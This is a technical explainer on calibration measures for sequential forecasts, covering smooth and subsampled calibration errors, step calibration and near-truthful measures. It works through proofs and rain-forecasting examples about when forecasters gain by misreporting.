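A forecaster can still gain by patching less often. Gokul and colleagues describe a version in which all the coin-flip days come first, then all the sure dry days, then all the sure wet ones. Suppose there are 100 days of each kind. The forecaster says 50% on the coin-flip days and sees how far the number of wet days is from half. It then says 50% on just enough sure days, about eight on average, to make half of its 50% days wet.

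| Measure (expected total) | Truthful | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth calibration error | 4.0 | 0 |
| SSCE | 2.8 | 2.1 |

Patching now lowers the error by about a quarter instead of removing it. It also takes away less of the marquee user's gain from truthful forecasts, about 4% compared with half in the three-day blocks.

### What Haghtalab and colleagues proved

Their main theorem is that truth is always within a constant factor of the best strategy. There is a fixed number c such that, for every process and every length of record,

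$$E[\text{SSCE}(\text{truth})]\;\le\; c\cdot \text{OPT}$$

where OPT is again the best strategy's expected error. The outcomes needn't be independent, so each day's chance of rain may depend on all the earlier weather.

SSCE is also complete and sound in the 2024 sense. A forecaster who is certain and right every day has an error of zero, and one who is certain and wrong every day has an error of at least T/4. If the chance of rain is always 50%, always forecasting 50% gives a total error on the order of √T, while always forecasting 60% gives at least 0.05T.

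A record can match the observed frequencies exactly and still have a positive SSCE. If it rains on exactly 50 of 100 days and the forecaster always says 50%, the smooth calibration error is zero but the SSCE is about 2. Unlike a fixed √T added to the error, this amount depends on the size of the misses and falls to zero when every forecast is certain and right, so SSCE remains complete.

### The proof in three steps

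The proof compares both the truthful forecaster and the best strategy with a single number that describes how unpredictable the weather is.

**Measuring the uncertainty.** Let q_t be the truthful forecast for day t, given the weather so far. The outcome then has variance q_t(1 − q_t), and the sum over the record is

$$V=\sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t(1-q_t)$$

For 100 days in the rain example, V is 16. In general V is random, because the weather so far may affect how uncertain later days are. Haghtalab and colleagues use the average of √V, but with V in place of √V when V is below 1. This exception covers processes with almost no uncertainty. If one day has a 1% chance of rain and every other day is certain, V and the truthful forecaster's expected SSCE are both about 0.01, whereas √V is about 0.1, which is ten times too large.

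**An upper bound on the truthful forecaster's error.** If the weights f were all equal, the truthful forecaster's error would be the size of a sum of random positive and negative misses, which is typically about √V. The weights may vary with the report, but only gradually, and Haghtalab and colleagues show that this variation increases the error by at most a constant factor.

The harder problem is that V and the forecaster's luck may be linked. For example, each day's weather might be a coin flip until the truthful forecaster has had a bad run, and certain from then on. An early end to the flips would then be a sign of bad luck. The proof divides the record into stretches, each with about twice as much variance as the last. Whatever happened earlier, the expected error within a stretch is at most on the order of the square root of its variance. These square roots grow geometrically, so their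 sum is at most a constant times the largest.

Any report is at least 50 points away from one of the two possible outcomes. On a day when the event has an 80% chance, every forecaster therefore has at least a 20% chance of missing by 50 points or more. In general, the chance of such a large miss is at least q_t(1 − q_t). If there are N large misses, the random sampling alone produces an expected error of at least a constant times √N, whatever the forecaster reports.

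The remaining step is to show that √N is usually at least of the order of √V. Haghtalab and colleagues cut the record into blocks with a variance of about 1 each. Every completed block has at least a 63% chance of containing a large miss, even if the forecaster adapts to everything it has seen. A process with a lot of uncertainty is therefore very likely to produce many large misses.

### Weather that works against the forecaster

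The theorem concerns a forecaster who knows the process, but a forecaster without that knowledge can also achieve a low score. Haghtalab and colleagues show that such a forecaster can keep SSCE to the order of √T on every sequence of outcomes, without randomising, even if an adversary chooses each day's weather after seeing all the earlier forecasts. They prove that SSCE is at most half the smooth calibration error plus a constant times √T, then use an existing method that keeps the smooth calibration error to the order of √T. No method can guarantee this for ECE.

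The guarantee makes a low SSCE achievable in practice, but it also limits how much a low score can show about whether a forecaster is informed. In the rain example, the truthful forecaster's SSCE is also on the order of √T, so an uninformed forecaster can come within a constant factor of an informed one.

The truthfulness theorem fails if the weather reacts to the forecasts. Suppose the first day has a 50% chance of rain. If the forecaster says 0% that day, every later day is dry. Otherwise, every later day also has a 50% chance of rain, independent of the other days. A truthful forecaster says 50% every day, and the error grows with √T. A forecaster who says 0% every day has an expected SSCE of 0.25, however long the record. The same example shows that a measure isn't truthful if its error grows without limit for truthful forecasts of coin flips but stays bounded for a forecaster who is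 wrong only on the first day. Haghtalab and colleagues consider such weather contrived.

### What the users need

A nearly truthful measure may still be a poor guide to whether the forecasts are safe to use. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) calls for forecasts that leave every user with low regret against the base rate, which the U-calibration error measures. Qiao and Zhao call a measure decision-theoretic if, on every record, it is at least some constant fraction of the U-calibration error. A low score on such a measure therefore guarantees every user low regret, whatever decision they face.

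SSCE gives no such guarantee. Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days, and the forecaster says 49.9% on the wet days and 50.1% on the dry ones. A user who acts only when the chance of rain is at least 50%, gaining 1 if it rains and losing 1 if it doesn't, acts on every dry day and no wet day, and so loses 50. Following the base rate of 50% would have lost the user nothing overall. But the SSCE is only about 2, almost the same as if the forecaster had said 50% every day, because 49.9% and 50.1% are so close that the SSCE barely distinguishes them.

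This happens because a user's action can change suddenly at a threshold, while SSCE changes only gradually with the reports. In the example, the difference between the two reports could be as small as we like without reducing the user's loss, so a decision-theoretic measure must give this record a high error. If the measure is also complete in Qiao and Zhao's sense, it must give a low error to reports of 50% every day, which match the observed frequency exactly. Any measure that is both complete and decision-theoretic must therefore jump when reports change slightly.

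Regret against the base rate is also a weak standard, because the hedging forecaster kept it low while making some users worse off. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) discusses a stricter standard, the calibration decision loss, which is the maximum swap regret among users with bounded payoffs. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) introduces a measure that limits how much miscalibration can harm any user. A principal can estimate it from a small sample at close to the best possible rate. A measure that bounds every user's swap regret also bounds their regret against the base rate, so the conflict described next applies to it too.

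### Why protecting every user conflicts with truth

Qiao and Zhao prove that no complete and decision-theoretic measure can be truthful, even approximately, on every process. Their proof returns to the process in which the chance of rain starts at 50% and moves in steps that keep halving. There, truthful forecasts lead one user, whose threshold is the chance's final value, to take the wrong action every day. The argument runs as follows:

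1. If the first step is small enough, the chance always stays so close to 50% that the weather is almost indistinguishable from fair coin flips.
2. A complete measure gives a low error to a forecaster who says 50% every day when the weather really is a series of coin flips. It must therefore give nearly the same low error here.
3. A decision-theoretic measure must reflect the regret of the user who is always wrong, so the truthful forecaster's error grows in proportion to T.

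If a measure's error on coin flips grows like √T, the ratio between the truthful forecaster's error and the best possible error grows at least like √T. Such a measure cannot be truthful within a constant factor, let alone exactly truthful, as ATB is in the batch setting.

Despite this result, truthful forecasts still give the highest expected gain to any user whose threshold is fixed in advance. The user in the proof differs for each sequence of weather, because the final value isn't known until the end. The conflict arises because the measure is determined by whichever user turns out to be unluckiest, and truthful forecasts can't protect every possible user from bad luck.

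Because the example depends on unlimited precision, Qiao and Zhao also asked what is possible when the true chances can't be so finely tuned.

### Step calibration

Their answer starts with a new measure, the step calibration error:

$$\text{StepCE}=\max_{\alpha}\,\Bigl|\sum_{t:\,p_t\le \alpha}(x_t-p_t)\Bigr|$$

To compute it, the principal sorts the reports from lowest to highest, keeps a running total of the errors and takes the total's greatest distance from zero. Like ATB, it divides the reports at a boundary, but it uses the worst boundary instead of averaging over all boundaries.

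This measure is decision-theoretic because each boundary corresponds to a user's threshold. Suppose a user with a threshold of 60% doesn't act on any of the days with lower forecasts and later regrets it. It must have rained on more than 60% of those days, but the forecasts were all below 60%, so the total error on those days is at least as large as the user's regret, measured in suitable units. A similar argument covers users who regret acting. Qiao and Zhao prove that the step calibration error is always at least one eighth of the U-calibration error.

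Unlike U-calibration, it also penalises hedging. When the forecaster says 40% on the 20% days, each day adds about 0.2 to the size of the running total, and the matching errors on the 80% days come too late to prevent that growth.

Step calibration alone doesn't stop patching, since the patching forecaster in the three-day blocks gets an error of zero. Qiao and Zhao therefore apply it to a random half of the days and average the error over all such samples, as with SSCE. The subsampled error is always at least half the original, so the measure remains decision-theoretic. An uninformed forecaster facing an adversary can keep either error to at most the order of √(T log T).

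The table shows approximate expected totals over 100 days in the rain example, with 50 days of each kind.

| Measure | Truthful (20%, 80%) | Flat (50%) | Hedging (40%, 60%) | Extreme (0%, 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth calibration error | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 11.6 |
| SSCE | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Step calibration error | 3.7 | 3.2 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Subsampled step calibration error | 2.6 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

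Without subsampling, the flat forecaster has a lower error than the truthful one under both measures. Subsampling removes this reward for withholding but doesn't add a penalty, so the two forecasters' errors are within about 1% of each other. Hedging raises the SSCE only slightly over a record this short, but roughly doubles the subsampled step calibration error.

### Independent outcomes and blurred probabilities

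When the outcomes are independent, Qiao and Zhao prove that the subsampled step calibration error is truthful up to a constant factor. The lower bound for every strategy is the same as for SSCE, because the highest boundary includes every sampled day. The upper bound comes from the behavior of random walks. If the days are sorted by their true chances, the truthful forecaster's total error follows a random walk as the boundary rises, and the walk's greatest distance from zero is typically of the same order as its distance at the end. Subsampled U-calibration has no such guarantee, even for independent outcomes, because it still rewards hedging.

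If the chances depend on earlier weather, their sorted order may also depend on luck, and the halving process relies on this. Qiao and Zhao deal with the problem through smoothed analysis, a method that Spielman and Teng developed to explain why an algorithm that is very slow in the worst case usually runs fast. Nature may still adapt to the past, but it can't set each day's chance exactly. It chooses a distribution that isn't too concentrated, such as a uniform distribution over a range of width c, and the chance is drawn from it. The forecaster learns the exact chance before reporting. In practice, the randomness could come from day-to-day variation in the evidence that a forecaster receives.

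The halving process then stops working once its steps are smaller than the blur, because truthful forecasts no longer separate the wet days from the dry ones. Qiao and Zhao prove that the truthful forecaster's expected error is at most

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{\log(1/c)}\right)\cdot \text{OPT}+\text{a power of }\log(T/c)$$

The factor grows slowly as the blur shrinks. Narrowing the range from one percentage point to a ten-thousandth of a point multiplies the factor by only about 1.7.

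A better analysis could not remove this factor for subsampled step calibration. Nature can hold the chance of rain roughly steady for a long stretch, then move it up if rain was more frequent than expected and down otherwise. It can do this about log(1/c) times before the moves become as small as the blur. A boundary at the final value then groups all the stretches on one side of it, and their errors add up instead of cancelling.

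### What a constant factor allows

Truthfulness up to a constant factor limits how much a forecaster can gain by misreporting, but doesn't guarantee that telling the truth is its best choice. In the example with 100 coin flips followed by sure days, patching gets a lower SSCE than truthful forecasting on the same weather, except when exactly half the flips come up wet and the scores are equal. A principal who hired whichever forecaster had the lower SSCE would therefore choose the patching forecaster about 92% of the time.

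The factor could also be large. It is about 1.4 in this example, but the theorem would still hold if the truthful forecaster's error were several times the lowest possible error on some other process. Haghtalab and colleagues don't state a value for c, and multiplying the constants in their proof gives roughly 20 million. The real factor is probably far smaller, since the proof uses loose estimates at many steps. Qiao and Zhao's bound for blurred probabilities is loose too. In the rain example with a blur of one percentage point, their upper limit on the truthful forecaster's error is larger than the number of days in the record unless the record is longer than a million days.

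So a forecaster paid a little for a low score might not bother to patch, while one competing for a contract would. Exact truthfulness cannot be achieved in the sequential setting, but Gokul and colleagues have since brought the factor very close to 1.

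## Why exact truthfulness fails in sequence, and how close one can come

Haghtalab and colleagues left open whether a complete and sound measure could make truthful forecasting exactly optimal when outcomes arrive one by one. In August 2026, Gokul and colleagues proved that none can, even if the outcomes are independent. Their proof uses the stricter definitions of completeness and soundness introduced by Hartline and colleagues. Gokul and colleagues also constructed measures under which a forecaster can gain almost nothing by lying.

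### A run of bad luck

Suppose n days each have an independent 50% chance of rain, and the next n days are certain to be wet. The truthful forecaster says 50% on each of the first n days and 100% on the rest. There is a 1 in 2ⁿ chance that the first n days are all dry. The forecaster's record then looks badly calibrated, because it never rained on the days with a 50% forecast.

A strategic forecaster tells the truth unless forecasting 50% on the days whose weather is certain would give it a record of n dry days and n wet days, all forecast at 50%. In that case, it keeps forecasting 50%, and its record looks perfectly calibrated. In every other case, it has the same record and error as a truthful forecaster. Its expected error is therefore lower than the truthful forecaster's under any measure that gives the calibrated-looking record a lower error than the truthful one.

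With ten coin flips, the opportunity to gain by lying arises in about one in a thousand records. Exact truthfulness allows no exceptions, so even this rare case breaks it. As in the earlier examples of patching with sure days, the forecaster lies by withholding information.

This example assumes that the measure ignores the order of the days. A principal might try to prevent the strategy with a measure that treats early and late errors differently, so that later reports can't offset earlier errors.

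### The general proof

To cover every measure, Gokul and colleagues compare two ways of producing a record. In both, each day is wet or dry with equal chance. In a calibrated record, the report is always 50%. In a miscalibrated record, the report is 100% on wet days and 50% on dry days, so it never rains after a report of 50%. The proof gradually turns one kind of record into the other:

1. If the records are long enough, a complete and sound measure gives the miscalibrated kind a higher expected error. Call the difference Δ.
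2. Consider mixed records, in which the first m days are of the miscalibrated kind and the rest are of the calibrated kind. As m goes from 0 to T, the expected error rises by Δ in total, so it must rise at some step.
3. At that step, only day m changes, and only if it is wet. Its report goes from 50% to 100%. So there is at least one opening, meaning a particular record of the first m − 1 days, after which a wet day m adds less to the expected error if the report is 50%.
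4. Now choose the weather to match this opening. Each earlier day with a report of 50% is a coin flip, and each with a report of 100% is sure to be wet. Day m is also sure to be wet, and all later days are coin flips.

A truthful forecaster says 100% on day m. But if all the earlier coin flips came up dry, as in the opening, the forecaster does better by saying 50%. A forecaster who lies only in that case has a lower expected error than a truthful one.

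The proof applies to records of any fixed length. If a measure separates these two kinds of record on average, it rewards lying under some weather patterns. ATB isn't affected in the batch setting, because the forecaster can't wait to see whether the opening occurs.

### How much the lie must gain

The same steps show how large the gain must be. Since the expected error rises by Δ over T steps, some step raises it by at least Δ/T. That rise comes entirely from the half of cases in which day m is wet, so the gain on those days is at least 2Δ/T. The forecaster can collect it only if up to T − 1 coin flips all come up dry. Its expected gain is therefore at least

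$$\frac{2\Delta}{T}\cdot\frac{1}{2^{\,T-1}}$$

Over 100 days, the guaranteed gain is about 3 × 10⁻³² times Δ. It is so small because the forecaster spends nearly all its time waiting for an opportunity that doesn't arise.

A lower daily chance of rain makes the required dry run more likely. If the chance is q instead of 50%, the multiplier becomes (1 − q)^(T−1)/(qT). For q = 10% and 100 days, it is about 3 in a million, though Δ also tends to be smaller. By choosing q low enough, Gokul and colleagues show that the largest possible gain can't shrink at any fixed exponential rate. For example, no complete and sound measure can make the gain halve with every additional 1,000 days forever.

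### Weaker requirements lead to the same result

The 2024 definitions of completeness and soundness are easier for a measure to meet, since they mostly concern forecasters who give the same forecast every day. Gokul and colleagues show that exact truthfulness is still impossible under these definitions if it must hold for every process, including those with linked outcomes.

Suppose every day has an 80% chance of rain, and one forecaster always says 80% while another always says 20%. Under any exactly truthful measure, the false forecaster's expected error is at most 16 times the truthful one's. This factor is the ratio of the odds implied by the two forecasts, 4 to 1 and 1 to 4.

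For a single day, the limit follows from comparing two beliefs:

- Rain is four times as likely at a chance of 80% as at 20%, and dry weather is less likely. The expected penalty for saying 20% is therefore at most four times as high when the chance is 80% as when it is 20%.
- When the chance is 20%, truthfulness means that saying 20% costs no more than saying 80%.
- By the same reasoning as in the first step, saying 80% costs at most four times as much when the chance is 20% as when it is 80%.

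Multiplying the two factors of four gives 16. For longer records, the proof removes one day at a time. The first day of an exactly truthful measure works like a proper score, and the remaining days form another exactly truthful measure, so the factor doesn't grow as the record gets longer.

If the truthful forecaster's average error vanishes, the false forecaster's must vanish too, so the measure isn't sound. The Brier score satisfies the limit, with an average loss of 0.16 for the truthful forecaster and 0.52 for the false one, but only because it isn't complete, since the truthful forecaster's loss doesn't vanish.

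Pahan Dewasurendra independently reached related results in two 2026 manuscripts, *No Perfectly Truthful Sequential Calibration Measure* and *Characterizing Perfect Truthfulness in Continuous Online Calibration*. According to Gokul and colleagues, Dewasurendra also requires truthfulness for every process and uses completeness and soundness conditions like those of Haghtalab and colleagues. Gokul and colleagues' main theorem requires truthfulness only for independent outcomes but requires stronger completeness and soundness conditions, so neither kind of result implies the other.

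### Ignoring ordinary bad luck

Since the lie pays only after extreme bad luck, a measure can remove most of the incentive by ignoring ordinary bad luck. Gokul and colleagues start from an existing measure, such as the average smooth calibration error, and change it in two steps. The result is

$$\text{Err}_{\text{new}}=\max(0,\ \text{Err}-\tau)\;+\;\lambda\cdot\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-x_t)^2$$

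The threshold τ and the weight λ both shrink towards zero as the record grows. One choice for a record of T days is to set both to T^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 days.

**Subtracting the threshold.** A truthful forecaster's error is rarely above τ, so its expected error after the subtraction is close to zero. No forecaster's error can be below zero, so a forecaster can gain very little by lying. This makes the measure additively truthful, meaning that a truthful forecaster's expected error is within a small amount of the best strategy's. On its own, though, this step achieves only a little, because over 10,000 days in the rain example, the truthful, coarse and flat forecasters would all have an error of practically zero, and none would have a reason to change its reports.

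The subtraction also doesn't limit the ratio between the truthful forecaster's error and the lowest possible error. If a strategic forecaster can get an error of exactly zero, even a tiny error by the truthful forecaster makes that ratio infinite.

**Adding a little squared error.** The second term is the Brier loss with a small weight. Let V be the average of q_t(1 − q_t), where q_t is the truthful forecast for day t. Because the Brier score is proper, no forecaster can have an expected loss below V. Suppose the truthful forecaster's expected error after the subtraction is at most ηV, where η is small. Then

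$$\frac{E[\text{Err}_{\text{new}}(\text{truth})]}{\text{OPT}}\;\le\;\frac{(\eta+\lambda)V}{\lambda V}\;=\;1+\frac{\eta}{\lambda}$$

The limit on the truthful forecaster's error has to be proportional to V. Otherwise, the ratio could be large for weather that is almost certain.

The new measure is still complete, because the weight on the squared error vanishes, and still sound, because the threshold vanishes too. Unlike adding a fixed amount to everyone's error, this change affects the forecaster's incentives, because patching now raises the Brier loss.

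### How close the factor comes to one

The remaining question is how small η can be. With the smooth calibration error and τ = λ = T^(−α), where α is between 0 and ½, Gokul and colleagues prove that for long enough records the factor is at most

$$1+\exp\!\left(-\frac{T^{\,1-2\alpha}}{64}\right)$$

A smaller α brings the factor closer to 1 but raises the threshold, so more miscalibration goes unpenalized. The gain from lying can shrink almost exponentially in T, and the lower bound shows that it cannot shrink much faster.

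The Laplace-kernel calibration error gives stronger guarantees on shorter records. Its square is

$$\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{s=1}^{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}e^{-|p_s-p_t|}\,(x_s-p_s)(x_t-p_t)$$

This multiplies the misses on every pair of days and gives more weight to pairs with similar reports. For a truthful forecaster, the products from different days average zero, because the later miss averages zero whatever happened before. Only each miss multiplied by itself remains, so the expected square is V/T. In the rain example, this is 0.16/T, so the typical error over 10,000 days is about 0.004. The threshold of 0.1 is 25 times larger.

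The table shows the limits on the factor that the inequalities of Gokul and colleagues imply when α is ¼.

| Days | Threshold and weight | Factor with smooth calibration error | Factor with Laplace-kernel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.178 | 1.07 | 1.008 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 1.02 | 1.00000001 |
| 100,000 | 0.056 | 1.00002 | 1 plus less than 10⁻³⁰ |

For SSCE, the earlier approximately truthful measure, the proven factor is a constant that doesn't improve with more data. In the example with 100 coin-flip days, 100 sure dry days and 100 sure wet days, the patching forecaster had the lower SSCE about 92% of the time. Under the new measure, with smooth calibration error and α = ¼, both forecasters' calibration errors are always below the threshold. Patching adds 0.25 to the total squared error for each sure day with a forecast of 50%, so the truthful forecaster has the lower error 92%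 of the time and ties otherwise.

The method doesn't work with ECE, because truthful forecasts that never repeat can have a large ECE however long the record is. Gokul and colleagues extend it to the distance from calibration and the interval calibration error, but the thresholds from their proof can be very high. With α still at ¼, the threshold for the interval calibration error is above 1, the largest possible error, for records of up to about 85 million days, so only the squared error counts in those records.

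The construction also faces the conflict that Qiao and Zhao found between approximate truthfulness and protecting every user. Like SSCE, the new measure barely distinguishes reports of 49.9% from reports of 50.1%, even when the difference changes a user's decision.

### What withholding costs

The squared error also gives the forecaster a reason to disclose what it knows. In the rain example, saying 50% every day raises the expected Brier loss by 0.09, so it raises the new measure by 0.09 times the weight. Over 10,000 days, the increase is 0.009. The table uses the smooth calibration error and α = ¼.

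| Forecaster | Expected error over 10,000 days | Over 1,000,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.016 | 0.0051 |
| Marquee renter (pooled reports) | 0.022 | 0.0070 |
| Coarse | 0.024 | 0.0076 |
| Flat | 0.025 | 0.0079 |
| Extreme | 0.022 | 0.075 |

The penalty for withholding still vanishes, as it must under any complete measure, but a record 100 times as long reduces it only by a factor of about three. The new measure also ranks calibrated forecasters much more reliably than ATB does. Their calibration errors are almost always below the threshold, so the ranking depends only on their Brier losses, and luck rarely reverses the order of these losses over a long record.

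The threshold can allow a lot of miscalibration. Over 10,000 days, the extreme forecaster's smooth calibration error of 0.1 is right at the threshold, so that forecaster does slightly better than the flat one. Over a million days, the threshold is much lower and the extreme forecaster does far worse.

This tolerance helps an informative forecaster who is only slightly wrong. A forecaster who says 81% and 21% instead of 80% and 20% starts to score worse than the flat forecaster after about 1,300 days under ATB, but only after about 140 million days under the new measure.

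### Whether the remaining incentive matters

Suppose the principal uses the Laplace-kernel version with α = ¼ over 10,000 days and deducts $1 million times the measure from the forecaster's pay. Whatever the weather, the forecaster can expect to gain at most about a thirtieth of a cent by lying. In the rain example, saying 50% every day costs the forecaster about $9,000.

A forecaster with limited computing power would have no reason to look for the lie. It would need to know the process well enough to recognise the rare histories in which lying helps, and then work out how each possible report affects the expected error. Patching under older measures is much easier because the forecaster only has to keep a running total of its misses. A program that learned by trial and error would probably never encounter a history in which lying helps under the new measure.

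However, these guarantees concern the expected error before the first forecast, for a forecaster who already knows the process. A real forecaster may be wrong about the process, and a large error is then no longer a one-in-a-billion event. For example, a forecaster with a broken instrument might say 80% every day for the first 5,000 days, while it rains on only half of them. If the forecaster then repairs the instrument and reports truthfully, its smooth calibration error over the whole record will be about 0.15, well above the threshold. By saying 70% on the remaining days when it believes the chance is 80%, it could cut this error by about 0.02 while adding only 0.00025 to the squared-error term. It then has a substantial incentive to patch, which the theorem doesn't cover.

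A more common problem is that the forecaster has a stake in the user's decision. The deduction of $1 million over 10,000 days is $100 a day for each unit of error. With the full Brier score at that rate, a forecaster who rents out marquees does best by reporting truthfully if he earns no more than $16 per rental. The new measure gives squared error only a tenth of the weight, so the limit falls to $1.60.

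At $10 per rental, the forecaster could report 60% every day. Its average report would be 10 points too high, which is at the threshold, so the calibration term would add almost nothing. In total, the false reports would cost it about $12,000 in expected pay and bring in an extra $50,000 from rentals. A user who trusted the reports would lose an average of 0.5 a day instead of gaining 0.5.
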